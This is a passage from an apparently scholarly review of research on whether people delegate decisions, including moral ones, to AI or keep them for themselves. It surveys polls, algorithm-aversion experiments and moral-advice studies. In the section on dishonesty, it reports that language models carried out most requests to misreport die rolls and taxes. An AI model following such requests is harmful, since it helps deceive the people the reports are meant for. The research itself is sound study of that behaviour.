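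The most recent figures are about medicine and come from *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. The survey found that 60% were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. People were generally open to AI doing administrative and medical tasks if a human reviewed the work. They were most receptive to AI translating for patients and least receptive to it deciding insurance claims.

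People can hold these views and still use a chatbot as one source of medical advice among several, and perhaps of emotional support too. In February, 20% of adults told Pew Research Center that they got medical advice from a chatbot, and 10% used chatbots for emotional support. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026) reports that 39% of adults thought chatbots did more to hurt than to help people who used them for loneliness, while 19% thought they did more to help.

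Wanting a human to make the final decision is also different from wanting to make it oneself. The woman with the spinal condition might reject a machine's recommendation and then defer to her surgeon. Pew's healthcare results show that many people prefer human judgement to a machine's, but they provide little evidence of how much people want to use their own.

### The price of control

In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap and Bosse (2025) separated these two preferences in three experiments. Participants chose between a human expert and an algorithm, and rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The experimenters randomly varied how good a result each would deliver and whether each left the participant with the final say. This conjoint design shows how much each feature affects people's choices.

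In the first experiment, 211 British adults imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income. The expert and the algorithm each offered a return of either 3% or 21%. Each would either recommend an investment and wait for approval, or take the money from the participant's account automatically. The second experiment was similar, except that the 210 participants received £1 to invest. In the third, another 210 people imagined using a dating service that picked matches with 75% or 95% accuracy.

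The table gives the share of the variation in preferences that each feature explained, adding together its effects for the expert and the algorithm.

| Experiment | Better result | Final say |
|---|---|---|
| Investing, imagined money | 46% | 3% |
| Investing, £1 of real money | 46% | Under 1% |
| Dating, imagined | 18% | 28% |

Participants barely cared about keeping the final say when investing, and with real money its effect was not statistically significant. In dating, it mattered more than accuracy or whether the adviser was human. When only the algorithm let participants keep the final say, their average preference was 5.55, well towards the algorithm. When only the expert did, the average was 2.22. Participants slightly preferred the human expert in dating and had no significant preference in investing. At least in these experiments, people who disliked giving up a decision also disliked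 giving it to a person.

The comparison between money and love is not entirely secure, because the importance of a feature depends on the range of values on offer. A return of 21% is seven times as large as one of 3%, whereas 95% accuracy is only about a quarter higher than 75%. If the two returns had been 9% and 10%, participants might have cared more about control. The real-money experiment also involved very small sums, and people who wouldn't bother to supervise £1 might well insist on supervising their pensions.

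Control also took the participants no effort, whereas in ordinary life it takes time. Suppose an agent makes 30 proposals a day and each takes three minutes to check properly. Its user would need an hour and a half to check them all. If she spent five seconds on each, she would finish in two and a half minutes but check very little. A respondent who says she wants to approve an agent's actions could mean either kind of approval, and only her behaviour would show which.

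Most respondents also had to imagine the agents they were judging. Wheeler and colleagues acknowledge that preferences may change once people experience real errors and savings. A person who wants to approve every booking might stop checking them after 50 good ones, or stop using the agent after one expensive mistake. Wheeler and colleagues also asked what people would pay to have a task automated, which makes a stated preference more concrete, although these payments were hypothetical too. The median was $10 for a single use, 28.8% of answers were zero, and one respondent offered $200,000.

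### What experts expected

People who want control can exercise it only if the systems they use allow it. In the summer of 2022, Pew and Elon University asked experts whether, by 2035, the designers of smart machines would let people easily control most of the technology-aided decisions that affect their lives. Of the 540 respondents, 56% said no and 44% said yes (Anderson and Rainie 2023, *The Future of Human Agency*). The respondents answered before ChatGPT was released (Elon University, *The Future of Human Agency*). They were not a random sample of experts, so the percentages describe only those who replied.

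The pessimists argued that companies and governments have little reason to give users control, and that many systems are too complex for users to direct. They also thought people value convenience and mostly haven't used the controls they already have. Paul Jones, an information scientist, gave the example of search engines, whose default settings people can change but seldom do. If he is right, surveys will overstate how much control people would exercise, even if everyone answers honestly. The optimists expected regulation and better design to protect users, and thought firms would need to keep their customers' trust.

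It is too early to score this forecast, and scoring it may never be easy, since people can disagree about what counts as "easily" controlling "most" decisions. The forecast also leaves open whether a loss of control would be bad. One respondent, Marcus Foth, thought it would be good if the humans now in control were no longer making the decisions in 2035, given the problems facing humanity and the planet.

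Elon's follow-up, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Being Human in 2035* (2025), covered people's abilities rather than the design of machines. About 300 experts predicted how AI would affect 12 human capacities over the next decade. They expected mostly negative change in nine, including deep thinking, moral judgement and the sense of agency, according to Elon University's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human*. A representative sample of American adults was more pessimistic, expecting more harm than good in all 12, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Public fears about the impact of AI systems*.

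The experts were less worried about three capacities: curiosity and learning, creativity, and decision-making and problem-solving. It seems odd to expect people to think less deeply without deciding any worse. Perhaps the experts were thinking of decisions people make with AI's help. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Experts' views on being human in 2035* (2025) asked them to compare 2035 with a time when people were not using advanced AI tools, but did not ask whether they meant decisions made with such tools or without them.

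## Experiments on choosing whether to delegate

Survey respondents can say they want control without having to pay for it. In some experiments, participants must give up money to keep a decision, and the amount they give up shows how much they value making it themselves.

### What people pay to decide for themselves

People may keep a decision because they expect to make it better than anyone else would. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) separated this reason from the value of the right itself. Participants played in pairs, as a principal and an agent. Whoever held the decision picked one of two projects, which suited the two players differently, and chose how much costly effort to put into it. More effort raised the chance of success. The principal stated which project and effort she would choose if she kept the decision, and the least effort she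 would require from the agent to hand it over.

At that minimum, she was indifferent between keeping the decision and delegating it. Each option amounted to a lottery with known odds and payoffs. Later, Bartling and colleagues showed her the same two lotteries with no decision attached and asked what guaranteed sum each was worth to her. If she cared only about payoffs, she should have valued them equally. On average, participants valued the lottery they had demanded for giving up control about 17% more than the one they got by keeping it, and this difference measures how much they valued control itself.

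The agent was a person with his own interests, and some principals may have disliked being overruled by him. Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, used algorithms instead. Their 50 participants first spent 120 rounds choosing between pairs of coloured shapes, trying to work out which shapes won £10 or avoided losing £10, but the outcomes were random. In each round of the second part, participants saw the success rate and fee of a new algorithm and decided whether to let it choose for them. When there was money to win, guessing earned £5 on average, so anyone who wanted only money would have delegated whenever the algorithm's expected winnings, minus its fee, were more than £5. This was true of half the offers.

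Participants delegated in only 29% of rounds. They refused nearly half of the good offers but accepted only 5% of the bad ones. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues estimate that the average participant would give up the choice only for an offer worth £8.15, which makes control worth £3.15 a round. When participants could only lose money, control was worth £4.18. Overconfidence explains a little of this, since participants thought they chose correctly 57% of the time, and allowing for it lowers the two values of control to £2.50 and £3.53. They also judged fairly accurately how well they were delegating, so they seem to have known that control was costing them money.

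These prices are high for a £10 stake, and they may be overestimates. Participants rated their own accuracy only once, at the end, and someone who expects to be right 57% of the time overall may still feel sure about a particular pair. Participants also had little to do besides choose shapes, whereas people usually have other uses for their time. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment by Owens, Grossman and Fackler that found a lower price. Participants bet on either their own answer to a quiz question or a partner's. Given their beliefs about their chances, they should have bet on themselves 56% of the time, but they did so 65% of the time, giving up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings.

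*Choosing (not) to choose* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp) found that a majority of participants valued making their own choices even when it brought no practical benefit, while a substantial minority were averse to choosing. In *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice* (DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, 2020), having a choice made participants more satisfied with their gains but not with their losses.

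The participants who paid to guess between meaningless shapes had nothing to reason about. The experiment is therefore evidence that people value decision authority, but it provides little evidence about whether they value using their higher-order abilities. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) also suggests that valuing one is different from valuing the other. It found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were not reliably more or less likely to delegate to AI than anyone else.

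### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In these experiments, people compared an algorithm with themselves. Psychologists have more often asked whether people would rather rely on an algorithm or a human, and their best-known results seem to contradict each other.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in a 2015 paper of that name. In several of their experiments, participants had to predict how well business students would do from their application details. Some first saw a statistical model's predictions and the actual outcomes, some saw a human's, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether the model's or the human's future predictions would determine their bonus. Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in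 a person who made the same mistake. In the first experiment, most participants who had not seen the model perform chose it, so those who rejected it after watching it were objecting to a machine they had seen make mistakes rather than to machines in general.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same researchers, reports a remedy. Participants predicted students' percentile ranks on a maths test, using either their own forecasts or a model's. Just under half chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. When they could adjust each forecast slightly, around 70% chose it, and it made little difference whether the limit was 2, 5 or 10 percentiles. Participants who could make adjustments also earned more as a result. An adjustment of 2 percentiles hardly changes a forecast, so participants seem to have wanted some say, but not necessarily a large one. A designer could use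 this finding to encourage people to rely on a good model, or equally to make them feel in control while the machine decides nearly everything.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported the opposite preference in *Algorithm Appreciation*. In one experiment, participants estimated a person's weight from a photograph, then saw a second estimate and could revise their own. Everyone saw the same second estimate, but some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants moved about 45% of the way towards the algorithm's estimate and 30% of the way towards the people's. The same pattern appeared in forecasts of songs' popularity and of whether two people would be attracted to each other.

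Much of the conflict comes from differences in design. Logg and colleagues' participants got no feedback on the algorithm's errors, whereas seeing those errors put people off in the 2015 experiments. They could also adjust their estimates partway towards the advice, while Dietvorst and colleagues made people choose one forecaster or the other. Someone who moves her estimate 45% of the way towards an algorithm's gives it more weight than she gives other people's, but less than she gives her own. If she had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and her own, she might well keep her own, and a researcher would record algorithm aversion. Logg and colleagues found some support for this, since the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgement. It also weakened among professional forecasters, whose accuracy suffered.

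How people learn about an algorithm's performance may also matter. In *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf varied how much participants earned by ceding control, and found that information about the algorithm's accuracy made them more willing to rely on it at some of these amounts. People who watch individual forecasts go wrong may remember the worst errors, whereas an accuracy figure covers all the forecasts.

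Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, such as giving dating advice, than for tasks that seem objective, such as analysing data. Describing a task in more objective terms made people more willing to use an algorithm for it. These findings fit the slight preference for a human matchmaker in Schaap and Bosse's experiments, but they don't explain why Logg and colleagues' participants preferred an algorithm's advice when judging romantic attraction, which also seems subjective.

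### Giving a decision to a person or a machine

If people dislike giving up decisions in general, an experiment that compares a machine only with the participant's own judgement will make them look averse to machines. Researchers can check for this by also offering a human delegate.

*Rise of the machines* (Candrian and Scherer, 2022) reports three studies of whether people prefer to delegate decisions to an AI or to another person. People preferred the AI, especially when the decision could lead to losses. Explaining how the delegate would reach its decision increased delegation to humans but not to the AI. The paper draws on research into social risk, the risk that comes from depending on someone else's behaviour. An explanation may ease the worry that a human delegate will be lazy or selfish, a worry people perhaps never had about the AI.

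A more recent pair of experiments supports their result and adds the comparison with deciding for oneself. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) had participants make hiring decisions in one experiment and forecasts in the other, with money at stake. Each participant could delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a human agent. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that the agents performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that apparent distrust of AI may be mostly a preference for making one's own decisions. If so, campaigns to build trust in AI will increase delegation less than their sponsors expect.

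This seems at odds with the Pew surveys, in which most Americans were uncomfortable with AI making diagnoses. But a participant in a laboratory risks a few pounds or euros on a task with a measurable result, and nobody has to account to a patient for the outcome. The experiments show that people have no general objection to a machine taking a decision that they would let another person take, but they don't show whether this extends to decisions about their health.

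Other people's reactions can also give someone a practical reason not to delegate. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) describes a game in which a lender could decide on a loan or delegate the decision, and the borrower then chose whether to repay. Lenders were again more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a human. Borrowers repaid less often when the lender had delegated, and less often still when the delegate was an algorithm, even though their financial incentives were the same. Borrowers explained this by saying that the lender had not put in much effort. A lender who approved loans personally might therefore earn more than one who delegated to a slightly more accurate algorithm.

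### Delegating the wrong decisions

People who are willing to delegate can still do it badly. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022), Fügener, Grahl and colleagues had people and an AI classify images. The AI was more accurate than the people. The two together did better than the AI alone when the AI could pass images to the people, but not when the people chose which images to pass to the AI.

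In a working paper on the same research, Fügener and colleagues (2019) report that participants appeared to appreciate the AI's help and diligently tried to follow a delegation strategy when given one. They delegated badly because they could not tell which images they were likely to get wrong, not because of algorithm aversion. Suppose a participant gets 95% of easy images and 45% of hard ones right, there are equal numbers of each, and the AI gets 80% of both. If she keeps the easy ones and delegates the hard ones, she and the AI will get 87.5% right. If she can't tell them apart and delegates a random half, they will get 75%, which is worse than leaving everything to the AI.

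People also have to judge the AI, and the 2026 experiment on belief updating suggests they learn about it slowly. Participants could delegate tasks involving grammar, travel and questions about pictures. They sensibly delegated more when they believed the AI was more accurate, but they revised that belief only about half as much as the evidence warranted under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. For example, someone with good reason to raise her estimate from 60% to 80% would raise it only to about 70%. Slow updating is a particular problem with AI models because a new version can make a user's experience of the old one out of date within months.

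The tasks in both experiments had correct answers. When a decision depends on the user's preferences, the user also has to communicate them to the machine. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested two ways of doing this with 267 Americans and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions describing how they liked to choose. One AI agent received the choices and another received the instructions. Each agent then predicted the same person's choices in 13 new pairs.

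The agent that had seen a participant's past choices was right 74% of the time, against 71% for the agent with the participant's written instructions. Two past choices were enough to match the average participant's instructions. Instructions that an AI wrote for the same task worked about as well as the choice data, so the difficulty lay in how participants wrote theirs. Participants also had to pick one of the agents to act for them, and their bonus could depend on that choice. They did not pick the better agent significantly more often than chance. Because the gap was only three points, the wrong choice usually made little difference, but participants believed the gap was much larger and were often wrong about which agent was better. They could not keep the decision for themselves, so the experiment measures how well people choose a delegate but not whether they want one.

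People may not want a machine that follows their own preferences, however. *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, from TWI, an economics institute in Switzerland, describes another experiment with lotteries. Most participants were willing from the start to delegate to an algorithm that maximised expected value. Noticeably fewer would delegate to one designed to follow the preferences shown in their earlier choices while avoiding obvious mistakes. They were also more likely to abandon this second algorithm after a round that paid nothing. Perhaps they trusted a simple rule more than a vague description of "modern decision science", or perhaps they wanted a delegate that would choose better than they did. The second explanation would be a problem for proposals such as Giubilini and Savulescu's, whose main attraction is that the machine applies the user's own values.

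### How much control to give up

Researchers can now vary how much control a person gives up to a machine by having the same language model help in different ways. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people bargained in groups of three, trading coloured chips that each player valued differently. Players kept part of their gains as a bonus. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. An "Advisor" recommended a move that the player could change, a "Coach" commented on a move the player had drafted, and a "Delegate" made the move itself, which the player could not veto. Players could also act without help on any turn.

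| Kind of help | Would choose it for another game | Used it for at least one offer when available |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | 72% |
| Coach | 15% | 62% |
| Delegate | 19% | 65% |
| None | 21% | – |

People's stated preferences after the games differed considerably from their behaviour during them. More than twice as many people preferred the Advisor as preferred the Delegate, but almost as many used the Delegate as used the Advisor when each was offered. Each game offered only one of the two, so the last column does not record a choice between them. It does show that many people who would rather have a veto will hand over a move without one.

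Zhu and colleagues argue that players lost out by preferring control. Groups with the Delegate achieved about 62% of the possible gains from trade, compared with 54% for groups without AI in an earlier experiment, while the Advisor made almost no difference. However, the Delegate's advantage was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing three kinds of help. The Advisor was also at a disadvantage, because players had 60 seconds for each offer and had to wait about ten seconds for the model's suggestion before they could review it. The researchers deliberately left out of the instructions that the model was better at the game than most people, so it was reasonable for players to want to check its moves.

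## Experiments on delegating moral decisions

People might let a machine make decisions about money, images and forecasts, like most of those in the last section, and still want to judge for themselves what is right. Most people say that machines should not make moral decisions. But when they face a moral choice of their own, a sizeable minority delegate it, and they are more willing to delegate it to a machine than to another person.

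### Stated aversion

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) asked American and Canadian participants to rate from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for a human or a machine to make life-and-death decisions. Each participant read about only one of the two.

| Decision | Human decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| How a car responds when lives are at risk | 4.33 | 2.80 |
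| Whether to launch a missile at a terrorist near civilians | 3.53 | 1.90 |
| Whether to perform a risky operation on a child | 3.43 | 2.71 |

Bad results don't explain the gap. In the medical case, participants thought it less acceptable for the machine to have made the decision even when the operation succeeded. In the military case, the gap was about as large when the strike succeeded as when it killed four children.

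Participants thought the machines had some ability to think and plan but almost none to feel, and these beliefs statistically accounted for much of their aversion to machines making moral decisions. When Bigman and Gray gave the medical computer an emotional voice, participants thought it slightly more able to feel but found its role no more acceptable. Describing the machine as an expert made its role more acceptable only when its advantage over the doctor was especially obvious.

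Another 100 participants chose who should decide about the child's operation. Four chose the machine, 32 the doctor, and 64 the doctor with advice from the machine. Most participants therefore accepted the machine's advice but objected to it making the decision.

Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found that people are wary of machines even as advisers. In their first study, 1,008 British participants read dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby to keep soldiers from finding a group in hiding. Some then read advice from a human expert, and others read the same advice from an AI. Participants trusted the AI less, were less willing to rely on it for other issues, and would blame someone more for following it.

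Even participants who agreed with the AI's advice had less confidence that they would agree with it next time. They seem to have treated a good answer from a machine as partly luck. Their doubt is reasonable if, as McGrath argues, nobody can independently check a moral adviser's record.

Both papers measure what people think of a machine that decides or advises in an imagined case. The participants did not have to make the choice themselves, so they had no decision of their own to hand over to the machine.

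### A real donation

Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, gave people a moral choice with real consequences, based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. If participants did nothing for 20 seconds, $5 would go to a charity to give one child a mosquito net. If they stepped in, $7 would go to a different charity to give seven children vitamin A. Mosquito nets and vitamin A both prevent deaths among young children. The experimenters carried out the decisions of about one participant in ten.

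Some participants could delegate the decision to an AI, and others could delegate it to another participant, whose own choice would then count for both of them. Anyone who delegated would never learn which charity received the money.

| Participants | Delegated to the AI | Delegated to a person |
|---|---|---|
| 800 people, mostly students, real donation | 17% | 7% |
| German and American adults, real donation | 30% | 16% |
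| German and American adults, imagined donation | 26% | 21% |

Most people in every group kept the decision for themselves. No participant was offered both a machine and a person as delegates, so the figures compare separate groups and do not show that anyone chose a machine over a person. The difference between the groups is still striking, because the aversion that Bigman and Gray found would predict the opposite.

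Making the donation real increased delegation to the AI and reduced delegation to a person, which widened the gap from about 5 points to 14. A survey that only asked people to imagine the choice would have underestimated their willingness to delegate to the AI. But the gap may be smaller when the human alternative is better. Participants could delegate only to a stranger with no known expertise, whereas someone with a real dilemma could ask a wise friend or a priest.

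In the first experiment, participants explained their choices in their own words. Of the 68 who delegated to the AI, 44% said it would make a better decision and 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Of the 27 who delegated to a person, 4% gave the first reason and 44% gave the second. The contrast is large, though both groups were small.

The participants who expected the AI to make a better decision had little to base this on, because Hüholt and Szech had told them nothing about how it worked. The researchers had trained it to imitate participants who made the choice themselves, so it had no moral expertise of its own.

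Hüholt and Szech suspect that people convinced themselves to trust the AI because it gave them a respectable reason to avoid the decision. To test this, they asked everyone in the larger experiment to rate AI's ability to make such decisions on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants who could delegate to the AI rated it at 2.81 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was imaginary. Participants who could delegate only to a person rated it at 2.47 in both cases. Participants were assigned to the groups at random, so existing admiration for AI can't explain the pattern.

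But the rise was less than a fifth of a point, and the average stayed below the middle of the scale. Facing a real choice may also have made some people think harder about what an AI could contribute. Self-deception probably explains some of the delegation, but the experiment does not show that it explains most.

Indifference is a less likely explanation. In the larger experiment, 17% of those who found the choice very easy delegated it, compared with 41% of those who found it very difficult. If people do the same outside the laboratory, they will delegate hard cases more often than easy ones. That would worry Vallor, since hard cases presumably give the most practice in moral judgement.

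### When delegation pays

*Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, by Tontrup and Sprigman, studied a choice from which participants could gain money, unlike the one in the donation experiment. It used the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money, here $10, and the other has to accept the result. The first player could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a code needed for payment. Using ChatGPT made the experiment much longer, but about 35% of these players did so, and they gave significantly less than the others.

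Players who generally cared more about others were more likely to involve ChatGPT, so the amounts were probably not lower just because selfish people were keener to use it. Players who held the AI more responsible for the outcome were also more likely to involve it. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that involving the AI made selfishness feel less bad, which matters most to people whose consciences would otherwise trouble them. Involving the AI seems to have given these players distance from their own judgement, though they did not need its help to decide.

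The distance depends on how people give instructions, as Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) found in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others delegated the reports to a simple program in one of three ways.

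| Who reported the rolls, and on what instructions | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A program following a rule that the participant set for each number | About 75% |
| A program trained on example data that the participant chose | About 50% |
| A program with a dial that the participant set between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

To cheat by writing rules, a participant had to specify, for example, that a roll of 2 should be reported as a 6. A participant using the dial only had to turn it towards profit, and the program then determined how to misreport the rolls. The results were similar in a second experiment, where participants could choose whether to delegate and about half did.

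Some of the fall in honesty may come from how Köbis and colleagues defined honesty. The dial had seven settings, and they counted only the one at the accuracy end as honest. Someone who picked a setting at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time, close to the rate they observed. The main findings held when they compared the size of the reported rolls instead, but careless use of the dial would have raised the reported rolls too. The fall from 95% to 75% is easier to interpret because participants who gave rules had to spell out each lie.

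People usually instruct language models in ordinary words. When participants did this, about a quarter said they had asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with rules. They did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked other people to. In a similar experiment on tax, participants asked machines to declare 83% of their income and people to declare 85%.

Human and machine delegates differed far more in whether they followed the instructions. Human delegates carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 60% to 95%. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. Still, the comparison shows that replacing a human delegate with an obedient machine removes someone who also judges whether the instruction is right and can refuse if it isn't.

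After trying both approaches in these last experiments, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future. This preference was strongest among honest participants, but most of those who cheated shared it.

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports that delegation made people less selfish in a game in which a group must contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. Selfishness is riskier there, because a player who contributes too little may lose out along with everyone else. People have also used human delegates to avoid being generous. The paper describes an earlier experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, in which people choosing a human agent to make donations for them tended to pick the ones who gave least.

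### Following a machine's moral advice

People may also defer to a machine that only advises them. One reason to expect this is that people think well of machines' moral answers when they don't know their source. Dolan (2024), in *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*, describes a study by Aharoni and colleagues in which people rated answers to moral questions. Participants did not know which answers came from an AI, and they rated the AI's as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy (Neuroscience News, *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments*). Together with Myers and Everett's result, this suggests that people distrust moral advice from machines more because it is labelled as coming from a machine than because of what it says.

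High ratings from readers are weak evidence that the advice is right, since people may be responding to fluent writing. Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist, told Scientific American that language models' moral reasoning is far better than the average person's. If he is right, Enoch's case for deferring to a more reliable judge would apply to the models.

The distrust that people express also has little effect on whether they follow the advice. Wolff (2026), in *What Should (A)I Do?*, compared advice from an AI and from a human in four studies:

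- In nine dilemmas about sacrificing someone to save others, advice to respect moral rules moved people's choices, but advice to do whatever produced the best outcome had little effect.
- In 20 everyday dilemmas, both selfish and unselfish advice moved people's choices.
- When people received advice from both advisers at once, they mostly followed it if the advisers agreed. If the advisers disagreed, people went by what the advice said and how helpful it seemed, whichever adviser it came from.
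- When people had already decided, advice against their decision led many to change it.

The AI's influence did not differ meaningfully from the human's in any of the studies. Wolff concludes that people use moral advice from either source as a shortcut to save effort.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday dilemmas to test whether people who follow AI moral advice are deferring to it or are convinced by its reasons. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns that it would sell for $300 online.

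In the first experiment, participants who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than those who read unselfish advice. The effect was similar whether they thought the advice came from ChatGPT or from a philosopher, although they rated the philosopher as more reliable.

In the second, some participants first used a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to give useless advice. It told one of them to deal with lazy teammates through daily interpretive dance. These participants rated the chatbot as much less trustworthy, but its later advice about the laptop or a similar dilemma influenced them as much as a good chatbot's advice influenced other participants. Raz and Enoch could defend deferring to an adviser with a proven record, but these participants deferred to one that had given them useless advice.

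The third experiment varied the reasons given for a recommendation to do the selfish thing, which all participants read. Some saw sensible reasons, some saw only a restatement of the dilemma in place of reasons, and some saw absurd reasons, such as that the laptop might become sentient and feel undervalued. The recommendation was as persuasive without reasons as with sensible ones, moving answers by about 8 points on average. Absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues infer that people defer as long as the advice seems good enough.

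This may underestimate how much the participants thought. The restated dilemma mentioned both prices, and an extra $100 is an obvious reason to sell online. A bare recommendation could have prompted people to consider that reason again and give it more weight.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found the same pattern and offer another explanation. In their experiment, later published as *Justification optional*, 1,269 people were no more likely to accept advice with reasons than advice without them, whether they thought the adviser was a chatbot or a human. Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma. They think chatbots worsen an existing problem by making advice so readily available.

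People seem to care about reasons when they choose between advisers. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read replies from three AI advisers to eight everyday dilemmas. For example, a parent who puts family first might have to choose between a promotion and more time with the children. One adviser would recommend time with the children because being present matters. Another would also recommend it, but because turning down the promotion now leaves the parent free for a bigger job later. The third would recommend the promotion because the money would help the family.

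Participants most often wanted to consult the adviser that shared their values but reached the opposite decision. They chose it about 40% of the time, 8 percentage points more often than the adviser that matched both their values and their decision, and 10 points more often than the one that matched only their decision. Perhaps they wanted someone who cared about the same things to challenge them. But the researchers inferred from the questionnaire which decision each person would favour, so participants may instead have agreed with this adviser's decision.

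Participants' preferences changed when they imagined giving the advisers new tasks. More of them chose the adviser that matched both their values and their decision, and more rejected all three. They chose no adviser 12% of the time when the task was to give advice and 38% of the time when it was to act on their behalf. People may value disagreement more in an adviser, who leaves the choice to them, than in a delegate, who decides for them.

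This is hard to reconcile with the finding that reasons don't make advice more persuasive, but the studies' designs may explain the difference. Participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* saw three replies together, which made the contrasts between their reasons obvious, whereas Landes and colleagues' participants saw only one. Someone who asks a single chatbot what to do also sees only one reply.

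### Shedding responsibility

The wish to avoid responsibility could explain several of these results. In the larger donation experiment, people who delegated felt less responsible for the outcome than people who didn't, and the difference was greater when the delegate was an AI. This is only a correlation, since people who already feel less responsible may be readier to delegate. But Hüholt and Szech also cite research by Steffel and colleagues, which found that people delegate more to other people when they are choosing for someone else and every option is bad. In those cases, they cared less about the delegate's expertise than about whether the delegate could take over the responsibility.

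Delegating to a machine does not reliably protect people from blame. In one experiment that Hüholt and Szech describe, people punished decision-makers who had delegated to a machine less for a bad outcome than those who had delegated to a human. In another, observers rewarded people less for choosing a machine. Myers and Everett's participants would blame someone more for following an AI's moral advice. The borrowers in the previous section repaid less often when a lender had used an algorithm. Delegating may therefore ease people's own feelings more than it reduces blame from others.

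The philosopher John Danaher argues that wanting this relief can be legitimate. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he discusses choices in which moral considerations conflict and no option satisfies them all. People can cope by convincing themselves that the choice was not really tragic, by delegating it, or by making it and living with the consequences. Each approach has drawbacks, and delegating to another person moves the burden onto them. A machine feels no guilt, so delegating to it could provide the same relief with fewer drawbacks. Danaher concludes that a "responsibility gap", where a machine makes a decision for which nobody is fully responsible, is sometimes good.

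Suppose an accident leaves the woman with the spinal condition unconscious. Surgeons ask her husband whether to attempt an operation that could either save her ability to walk or kill her, and nothing she has said shows which she would choose. If he agrees and she dies, he may blame himself for the rest of his life. A machine that chose equally well could spare him this without putting her health at greater risk.

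The usual reply is that responsibility does not transfer to the machine, which can't explain itself to the woman's family, apologise or make amends. The husband decided to use it knowing that either outcome was possible, so he remains answerable for the result even if he feels better about it. Danaher's defenders can accept that he is responsible for delegating and still say that this is a lighter burden than having chosen the operation that killed her. Hospitals do something similar when a committee, instead of the bedside doctor, decides which patient gets the last ventilator, although the committee's members, unlike a machine, can answer for their decision.

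Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that something is lost even if the AI always reaches the same conclusion as a human expert. She is concerned with people whose roles or relationships oblige them to decide, such as judges and doctors. She thinks that when they outsource a high-stakes decision, they risk degrading their own dignity and that of the person it affects. If this extends to marriage, the husband owes his wife his own attention to her case as well as a good outcome. Much may depend on what the wife would have wanted, since some people would want their spouse to make the decision and others would rather spare them from it.

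Danaher's argument also requires people to be honest with themselves. If a choice has no right answer, tossing a coin would work just as well, and nobody would expect the toss to produce a better decision than their own. Yet many of the participants who let the AI choose a charity said that it would make a better decision. They were treating the choice as having a right answer that the machine could find, which is closer to denying the tragedy than to accepting it. His argument would support them only if they had recognised that neither they nor the machine could find a right answer. It doesn't support the people who turned the dial towards profit, because a few extra cents are not a moral consideration that competes with honesty.

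## Experiments on accepting a machine's answer

People can give up a judgement without ever deciding to delegate it. Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually wants information, but the reply often includes a conclusion, and she may adopt it before she has formed her own. The woman with the spinal condition might ask how long recovery takes and read at the end of the reply that the operation is worthwhile for someone like her. If she then agrees to the operation, she has in effect let the chatbot choose. She may not even have to ask a chatbot, because search engines increasingly show AI-written summaries by default.

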